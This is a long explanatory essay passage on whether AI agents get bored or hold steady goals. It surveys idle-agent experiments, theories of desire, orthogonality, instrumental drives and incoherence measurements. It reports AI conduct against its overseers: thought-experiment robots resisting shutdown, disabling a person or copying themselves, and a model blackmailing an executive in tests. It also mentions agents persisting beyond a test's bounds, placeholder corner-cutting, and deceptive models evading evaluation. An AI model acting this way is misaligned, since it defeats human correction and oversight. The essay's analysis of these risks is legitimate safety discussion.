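The networks hadn't changed, so whatever the agents had learned was in their files. When the researchers deleted from one agent's files every mention of making cubes with the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, the most that the original twelve cubes allow. Another agent had learned to throw blocks higher by releasing them in mid-jump. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed the trick, because the AI coding tool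 that wrote it had added the necessary physics without being asked.

This is good evidence that the agents learned something useful, but weaker evidence that they were playing, because assigned work can teach useful things too. The experiment compared thirty hours of experience with none, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have learned less from thirty hours of assigned practice.

Some of what the agents learned was wrong. The agent that never climbed had noted as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and it advised its later selves that climbing was a dead end. Its belief that it couldn't do much else may be part of why it made 25 drawings, which look like the result of a passion for drawing.

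### Curious by instruction

Nobody gave the agents a task, but Digital Trends' report that they had no instructions about what to do next is true only in that sense. Each agent had a file describing its character, which included the words "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and said that it loved exploring and learning new things. Whenever it stopped, it received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers' project page, Clawblox's *Is this Machine Playing?*, discloses both the curious disposition and the prompts to continue.

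An agent told that it gets bored easily may change activities because it is playing that character. To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the character file and with a much shorter system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the character file probably wasn't the main source of the variety.

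How long an agent stays with each activity is a more useful measure of boredom than the range of its activities. Two people could both draw, climb and juggle in a day, with one changing activity every ten minutes and the other every three hours. To find out whether the words "You get bored easily" had any effect, the researchers would need to compare these times for agents with and without the file.

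The five agents still received the prompts to continue and still had the memory files. The knowledge file came with instructions to record techniques, mark some entries as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. For an agent on an empty island, those instructions are a fairly strong hint to run experiments.

Agents built on other companies' models show that such hints aren't enough. The researchers ran five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, using the full prompt and the file that called them curious and easily bored. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their own files than the Claude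 agents did. If every capable model had a built-in need for engagement, one would expect these agents to have done more. The difference may come from how the companies train their models, or from the coding tools, which were different for each model.

Cloos and colleagues reset the agents every hour because after a few hours an agent became less active and often fell into "idling loops". Summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to prevent this. Each run was therefore a series of thirty one-hour visits connected by notes, as if someone restored a copied clerk to her fresh state every hour and handed her a diary.

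Boredom is supposed to push towards another activity, and these agents drifted towards none, though a bored castaway might also end up lying on the beach. The researchers don't say what caused the idling, but it may have been self-conditioning, as in Sinha and colleagues' long additions. Once an agent has answered several prompts with a full stop, it is likely to answer the next one the same way. If so, deleting the full stops from the context window should get the agent to act again, even with the rest of its history intact.

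### Projects, experiments and philosophy

An earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), gave agents no island or body. They could store and retrieve notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Szeider ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and whatever the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became part of its input for the next.

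The system prompt said that the agent had no external task and could do what it wanted. It also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" The agent couldn't stop early, because the program started a new cycle whenever the agent finished one.

Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project. OpenAI's o3 recalled what it knew about ants and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes. It then wrote code to test the idea and, since it couldn't run the code, looked for bugs by reasoning through it. Other agents experimented on themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. It called the mismatch a "fascinating result". The remaining agents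 turned to philosophy, usually about their own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 started with the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and decided that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

The pattern depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
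| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also used settings that made the models choose their words with little or no randomness, so some of the consistency is unsurprising. The settings can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 had one of the least random settings and was the only model to show all three patterns. The operator may also have influenced the results. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it.

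Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training rather than real self-awareness. This explanation fits the OpenAI models well, because a model trained to complete tasks may invent one when it isn't given any.

None of the agents asked for more abilities or complained about their tools or about existing in separate cycles. A person with only a notebook and a rarely used telephone would probably have complained. This is weak evidence against Elpidorou's worry about confined machines, because ten cycles is a short confinement. Szeider also had the system warn an agent when its reflections were becoming repetitive, but the agents rarely triggered the warning. We would need a much longer run to find out what they do after they use up their first ideas.

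Asking another model whether an agent had been bored would not help much either. Szeider had all six models rate the same eighteen records on a ten-point scale, from no experience to something like full human consciousness. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In 2025, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other after openings such as "You have complete freedom". According to passages from the company's report quoted in Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself*, at least 90 per cent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.

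Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. Even in some automated tests that gave the model a task or a role, the copies reached the same state within 50 turns about 13 per cent of the time.

A small bias could be enough to produce this. Suppose each reply is 10 per cent warmer than the message before it. After seven replies the conversation is about twice as warm as at the start, and after thirty it is about seventeen times as warm. A human partner would usually change the subject or leave well before then. Two copies of one model have the same bias, so neither corrects the other.

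When Anthropic allowed the copies to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but hadn't started sending emoji or fallen silent. They didn't necessarily leave because they were bored. Most people who say thank you and goodbye aren't bored, and Anthropic described these conversations as coming to a natural conclusion.

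The early endings cast doubt on the idea that Claude seeks bliss when it is free. The spiritual stage may be what the model produces when a conversation has finished but another reply is still due. Guests who have said goodbye also have to keep talking if their taxi is late, and what they say then isn't a good guide to their interests. The empty messages look a lot like the full stops on the island.

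### Tired agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post apparently spontaneous remarks, opened in January 2026. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 361,605 posts from 47,379 agents over 23 days. They classified posts and comments by emotion, and fear made up 42.6 per cent of those that weren't neutral. They also found agents expressing distress about their own condition.

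A Moltbook post in which an agent asks for a rest or complains of stress may not show how agents feel when they are off duty, because a person could have written it or told the agent to write it. Dube and colleagues inspected OpenClaw, the software that runs most of the agents there, and concluded that what an agent posts depends mainly on its identity file, its instructions and the rest of its context window. Someone setting up an agent could prompt such complaints by writing "you are overworked" in the identity file. Cloos and colleagues could remove Eko's character file, which was also modelled on OpenClaw, and run the agents again, but a reader of Moltbook can't tell what an agent would have posted without its file.

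Counting the posts wouldn't solve the problem. The most active 1 per cent of agents produced 76 per cent of all posts and comments, so a common complaint may come from a handful of accounts. Dube and colleagues suggest that the distress comes from the human language the agents learned from, which would make it imitation. An agent may also repeat a complaint it has read on the site.

### What would count as boredom?

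Without prompting, these models often stop. Cloos and colleagues mention that the model frequently signalled that it was done and waited for another message, as one would expect of an assistant trained to answer requests. Each experiment therefore had something that kept the agent going: a message on the island, a new cycle in Szeider's study, and the other copy's reply in the conversations. The experiments thus show what a model does when it has no task but has to do something.

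An agent would show boredom, in the functional sense, if it left an activity it had mastered and nobody had told it to explore, described it as easily bored or prompted it to carry on. The island runs come close in places but don't meet this standard. An agent that stops climbing after it reaches the Spire may simply have finished. The agent that drew 25 figures reviewed a list of what it had already built and chose a shape that was missing. A web crawler gets variety in the same way, by keeping a list of the addresses it has visited. The agent also never left drawing for long.

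Agents can also stay with something long after a person would give up. In AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, seven agents had a week to complete as many computer games as possible, working three hours a day. GPT-5 picked a game within a minute and played it for the rest of the week. None of the seven won anything. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that in a later version without a group chat, agents again stuck with whichever game they found first. Their assigned goal may have kept them from leaving, but it was to complete many games, so a restless player would have had a good excuse to try another.

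A proper test needs an activity with no natural end, such as throwing a block through a ring. In one version of the island, the physics would stay the same, so the agent would soon stop missing. In the other, the physics would occasionally change in ways the agent could work out, so it would always have something left to learn. Each throw would produce about the same amount of text in both versions. The agent would have no character file or advice about hypotheses, and it could throw again, do something else or end the session.

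If agents left the fixed version sooner, they would be responding to something like a fall in learning progress. If they left both versions after about the same number of throws, the cause would more likely be the length of the text, or an idea they picked up from human writing about how long people spend throwing blocks at a ring.

The researchers need to keep the agent going without telling it to. If nothing follows its turn, the agent may end the session before it has mastered anything. A message such as "Please don't stop" would prevent that but spoil the test. Instead, after every turn, the researchers could send a plain report of where the blocks are. Then, if the agent gave up throwing and went to look at the far side of the island, nobody would have suggested it.

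## What should we expect machines to want, and how steadily?

An agent that puts down its block and walks away to see the far side of the island seems to want a change. Whether it wants anything depends on what wanting is, and many philosophers define wanting without mentioning feelings.

### Wanting as a disposition

On the dispositional account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A woman who wants coffee and believes the café is open will walk to the café. If she learns that it has closed, she will try another café or make coffee at home. Her actions change with her beliefs, but they are all attempts to get coffee.

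In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this account to agents built on language models. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model decided what each resident did. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program stored what this resident observed, picked out the important memories and had the model write a plan for each day. The resident met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

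Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this agent wanted the party. A sentence in its files stated the goal and directly affected what it did. Without mentioning the goal, an observer would have trouble explaining why the agent had all those conversations.

One objection to the idea that machines can have desires comes from the hedonic theory, which holds that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. On this view, a machine that feels nothing wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act purely from duty and get no pleasure from it. They add that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could tell that they had desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

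A harder objection involves people whose dispositions seem pointless even to them. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, though not to hear music or news. It would be odd to say that the radios appeal to him. Some philosophers therefore distinguish bare dispositions from attraction, and count only attraction as relevant to how well someone's life is going.

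Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way there from its basic goals. The party planner would pass this test, because it invited people to have a party. An agent that replies with a full stop because its last five replies were full stops would fail, since the habit doesn't serve any goal.

*Desire homuncularism*, a paper on what gives a mind moral standing, suggests that this is still too generous. It compares the goals of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to a thermostat's. AlphaGo has a complex model of the game but only a "thin" goal of winning, and we hesitate to say that it cares. Language models may also be "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", a phrase the paper borrows from the philosopher Keith Frankish. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues that nothing can be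 good or bad for a machine unless it is sentient.

These objections matter a great deal for what we owe machines, but less for predicting what machines will do, because a machine with a thin goal and no feelings can still invite the whole town to a party. Prediction depends mainly on how stable the machine's disposition is. For example, a party planner that learned its venue had closed might look for another one, or it might forget about the party.

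The evidence on whether models have steady preferences is mixed. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices. The two agreed for some models and in some conditions, but in another experiment the models' responses generally changed when the researchers altered the set-up. A later conference paper, also called *AI Wellbeing*, measured in several ways what models treat as good or bad for them. It found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models, and that models try to end bad experiences when they can. The closer agreement suggests that preferences become more stable as models get larger, though a preference that different measures agree on could still change with the wording of a question.

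### Any goal with any intelligence

If machines can want things in this sense, intelligent ones may still not want sensible things. Bostrom (2012) argues this in *The Superintelligent Will*, the source of the orthogonality thesis that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to their cube maker. The thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, which Bostrom defines as skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. If the thesis is right, an extremely intelligent machine could spend its existence counting the grains of sand on a beach.

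A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look just as effectively for the quickest way to lose.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *The Domain of Orthogonality* defends a more serious objection, that moral truths might motivate anyone who understands them. If they do, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals would be impossible.

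Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals the machines people build will have. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* goes a little further and argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can build one with any of a very wide range of goals. Even that leaves open which goals they will choose or produce by accident.

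### Would boredom save us from a pointless goal?

The machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's example has a pointless goal, titanium cubes. Boredom won't make it give up the cubes if intelligence doesn't require a capacity for boredom and the machine hasn't acquired one in some other way.

The orthogonality thesis supports only the first premise. The second depends on how the machine was made, and Bostrom lists inheritance as one way to predict what a machine will want. He was thinking of accurate copies of human brains, and he warned that copying or later improvements could corrupt the original person's goals. Language models inherit more loosely from human writing.

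Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build a machine with one simple goal than one with human-like values and dispositions. So far, developers have built the most general systems by training them on human text, and the systems have picked up many human-like dispositions from it. No programmer writes a goal like "make cubes" into a language model's code. A future system might be trained much more heavily on rewards, and then the second premise could hold for it.

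A machine that got bored as people do might still be dangerous. Boredom pushes people towards something different, not necessarily something better, so a machine that tired of making cubes might move on to pyramids. It might also take a long time to tire of cubes. People have spent absorbing careers in the cardboard box business, and making cubes on an enormous scale would require the machine to prospect for ore, design factories and outwit anyone who objected.

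### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

We can sometimes predict what a machine will do without knowing its final goal, because the same means are useful for many ends. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes this argument about sufficiently advanced systems of any design. It defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers would improve its chess, so it will try to get them and may copy itself onto other people's machines. It doesn't need greed or a fear of death to do any of this. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, although some adults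 in his audiences had screamed at him.

Bostrom gives a similar list of instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

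A machine has a reason to keep its goals from changing, because if they change, its future self will stop working for what it wants now. If a chess robot could rewrite its own program and saw that boredom would make it give up chess next year, then by this reasoning it should remove the boredom. It would have less reason to do so if it also wanted variety for its own sake. Many people, for example, would refuse a pill that made them happy to iron shirts for ever.

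The argument also suggests that a machine may not stop when its work seems complete. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still be slightly unsure that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. Each check helps less than the last, but the agent will continue as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

This depends on checking being free. Suppose success is worth 1,000 points, there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong, and each check lets the agent find and fix 90 per cent of the remaining faults. The first check reduces the chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent:

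gain from the first check = 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9 points

gain from the second check = 1,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.9 points

The agent never stops checking if there is no penalty, but it checks once and stops if each check loses it 1 point. A person would probably stop after a few checks out of boredom or satisfaction. A machine that gets neither bored nor satisfied needs a designer to give it a reason to stop, though a very small penalty is enough.

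### Is the wish to dominate another human foible?

Some sceptics think people who worry about such machines are projecting a different human trait onto them. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker accused them of assuming a "parochial alpha-male psychology". In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear that robots will conquer us to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources. A machine that people designed could just as easily use its intelligence to serve them.

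Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make a similar case in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They write that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador think the desire for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

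Pinker separates intelligence from goals, which is nearly the same idea as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to dismiss the idea that machines would get bored. All four agree that a machine needn't have human motives, but they disagree about whether a machine without them would leave us alone.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the case for worry to LeCun and Zador in an exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot expects:

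- 0.99 of a coffee if it leaves the person alone
- 1 coffee if it presses the button

So it presses the button, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a taste for power.

LeCun replied that only very stupid designers would build such a robot without safeguards. In this example, a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button would be enough, because pressing would then be worth 0.95. He also pointed out that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

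Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The penalty on the button doesn't apply to the force field, so a robot that uses the force field can again earn the full reward for fetching coffee. A designer who adds penalties one at a time has to think of every harmful shortcut before the robot finds it. Russell's real-world example was Facebook, which had rewarded its system for getting people to click. LeCun had cited Facebook's later decision to drop this objective as evidence that people can fix their mistakes, but Russell took the same history as evidence that clever people put wrong objectives into powerful systems.

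LeCun also argued that instrumental goals motivate behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals like orangutans would try to dominate too. But an orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others, so its peaceful behaviour doesn't show what it would do if domination were a good way to get fruit.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can align a machine's objectives with human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk with humanity at stake.

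Pinker and LeCun are right that we shouldn't expect machines to lust after power just because some people do. But Russell's robot shows that a machine without that lust can still be unsafe. His example depends on the machine planning ahead and caring about little besides its goal, so it doesn't show that every machine will grab power. An assistant that reads each request, answers it and stops may never meet those conditions.

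A machine's goals are less likely to lead to boredom than to domination. Almost any lasting goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on, so self-protection can arise without a survival instinct. But a machine hardly ever has a reason to abandon a goal because of the goal itself. It may explore, as the agent with two levers did, but only to get more of what it already wants.

### Getting smarter and messier

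All this assumes that a capable machine will pursue something consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, doubted it. In his "hot mess theory of intelligence" (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), he proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strict requirement, and he thought it would become harder to meet as a system became more complex. People, for example, are more intelligent than ants but pursue their goals less consistently, as when they join a gym and don't go.

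His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the people surveyed were his friends. They may also have known far more about the contradictions of famous people than about those of ants.

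Omohundro expected a machine able to improve itself to notice inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and never becoming better off. Bostrom is less sure, because removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that rarely meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them.

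In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, and several colleagues tried to measure the problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is consistent from one attempt to the next. They use a standard result from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual errors from that average. Incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

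incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For example, suppose someone measures how many minutes three clocks are wrong by:

| Clock | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 minutes fast | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 minutes fast or 3 minutes slow, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 minute fast or 5 minutes fast, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

A clock that is always three minutes fast can be as inaccurate as one whose error varies unpredictably, but only the first can be corrected, by subtracting three minutes. A machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal is like the first clock, and one that fails differently each time is like the second.

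### What the measurements found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and answered questions meant to reveal dangerous tendencies. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

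The questions that drew longer reasoning also produced more incoherent errors, partly because they were harder. To account for this, the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate. On software tasks, attempts with more actions were also more incoherent.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a model may write more on the attempts where it is already unsure. When the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the larger budget let the models catch some of their mistakes.

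The effect of model size on incoherence depended on the difficulty of the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors on easy questions were less incoherent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 0.2. If a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, its incoherence is 0.5, even though both its bias and its variance are lower.

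In a more controlled test, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original value and the bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, averaging nine answers would reduce incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent that sends emails or deletes files usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo them.

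Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They still think wrong goals matter, and argue that their results make it more important to study how badly chosen rewards produce such goals.

### Why an erratic machine could still be dangerous

Critics object that incoherence is only a proportion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with tiny errors counts as extremely incoherent if its bias is even tinier, and that a rock counts as extremely coherent. We can't infer much about danger from either score. It also objects that the "Hot Mess" paper assumes away deceptive models. A model that gave correct answers in every test while waiting for a chance to do something else would have no errors to measure.

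The blackmail test by Sofroniew and colleagues shows why the proportion can mislead. The unsteered model blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of trials. If blackmail counts as an error of 1 and anything else as 0, the calculation is:

- mean squared error = 0.22
- bias² = 0.22² ≈ 0.05
- variance ≈ 0.17
- incoherence ≈ 0.78

By this measure the behaviour was mostly incoherent, even though in the trials where the model blackmailed the executive, it acted on a plan that made sense. Steering the model towards desperation raised the blackmail rate to 72 per cent, which would have reduced the measured incoherence to 0.28.

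An erratic system may also get more than one try. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of causing some disaster, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 30 tries is 96 per cent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that we should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. A drunk driver, for example, can do serious harm without having very coherent goals.

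The tasks in the 2026 study also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe they involved no serious mismatch between what the models were trained to do and what people wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they worry that it would come to cause most of a capable model's errors, because the other kinds of error would shrink. Russell's coffee robot has this mismatch, so it would press the button even if its training went perfectly.

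The measurements also don't show that models lose interest. Incoherence is measured by comparing separate attempts, so an agent that never drifted or got bored would still be incoherent if it misunderstood the instructions in a different way each time. However, one result bears on what models want. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. We would expect more consistent answers if it had a settled wish to survive, unless it had a reason to hide that wish.

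### Evidence of persistence

METR's time horizons show that models can keep working long enough to be useful. In August 2026, METR also reported on AI agents that had persisted where nobody wanted them to, pursuing a test well beyond its bounds. This is hard to explain as random error alone, since such errors seldom add up to a sustained effort in one direction. But we can't infer from one incident how often agents do this, or whether they would pursue anything else as hard.

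Persistence can also come from repetition instead of desire. GPT-5 may have stayed with one computer game all week because it wanted to win, or because its context window was full of that game, which made it likely to keep playing. The dispositional account suggests testing this by blocking the agent's usual method. An agent with a goal should then look for another way to reach it, as the woman does when her café is closed. An agent that is only repeating itself should keep trying the blocked method or stop.

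Researchers could also remove the goal and leave the method available. For example, they could tell the party planner that Valentine's Day had been cancelled. If it went on inviting people, it would resemble the man with the radios.

### Three expectations

There are at least three pictures of a capable machine in these arguments: a tireless optimiser like the cube maker, a human-like character of the sort that Marks and colleagues describe, and an erratic system like Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess. They lead to different expectations:

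| | Tireless optimiser | Human-like character | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull tasks | Finishes them if that serves its goal, and cuts corners if that serves it better | Complains, hurries or quits when its character would | Makes mistakes that depend on difficulty, not on dullness |
| Long tasks | Changes its methods but keeps its aim | May flag, depending on who it is playing | Identical copies end up with very different results |
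| Idle time | Gathers resources, checks its work and prepares, unless it has a reason to stop | Takes up hobbies, talks or rests | Does something different on each run, or gets stuck in a loop |

A single observation often fits more than one explanation. When the agents translating Bun replaced difficult functions with placeholders, they could have been optimising for code that compiled or playing a programmer who cuts corners. One could test which explanation is right by changing only how the work is scored. Agents that were optimising should stop using placeholders once doing so loses points, while agents playing a programmer who cuts corners might leave out something else instead.

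Researchers need to run the same long task many times, because a single failure doesn't show whether an agent has a steady fault or had bad luck. An agent that fails thirty times in the same way has something like a bias, but if every failure is different, variance is the better explanation, even if the agent says it was tired.

Idle time should distinguish the three pictures most clearly, because no task hides the machine's own preferences. The results so far don't fully fit any of them. The agents on the islands diverged from identical starts, as erratic systems would, but many developed recognisable habits within a run, which is more like characters. Omohundro would expect a strong optimiser to want more abilities. None of Szeider's agents asked for any, although a cautious optimiser might not ask either.

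AI assistants often stop and wait when no one prompts them. An optimiser would do the same if its only goal were to answer the present request, and so might a character who is supposed to be a good assistant. The two would differ if the machine expected another request tomorrow and its goal included answering it, because the optimiser would then have a reason to prepare tonight.

These pictures can also be true of one machine at once. Human writing may supply its character, rewards may determine how hard it pursues a result, and chance may decide which of several plans it follows on a given day. Someone who gives such a machine ten thousand records to check could have two copies do the work separately and compare their answers. That would reveal many of the erratic mistakes, because the copies would often disagree, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake they shared. If training had taught both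 copies to skip records that are hard to read, they would skip the same ones and their answers would match.
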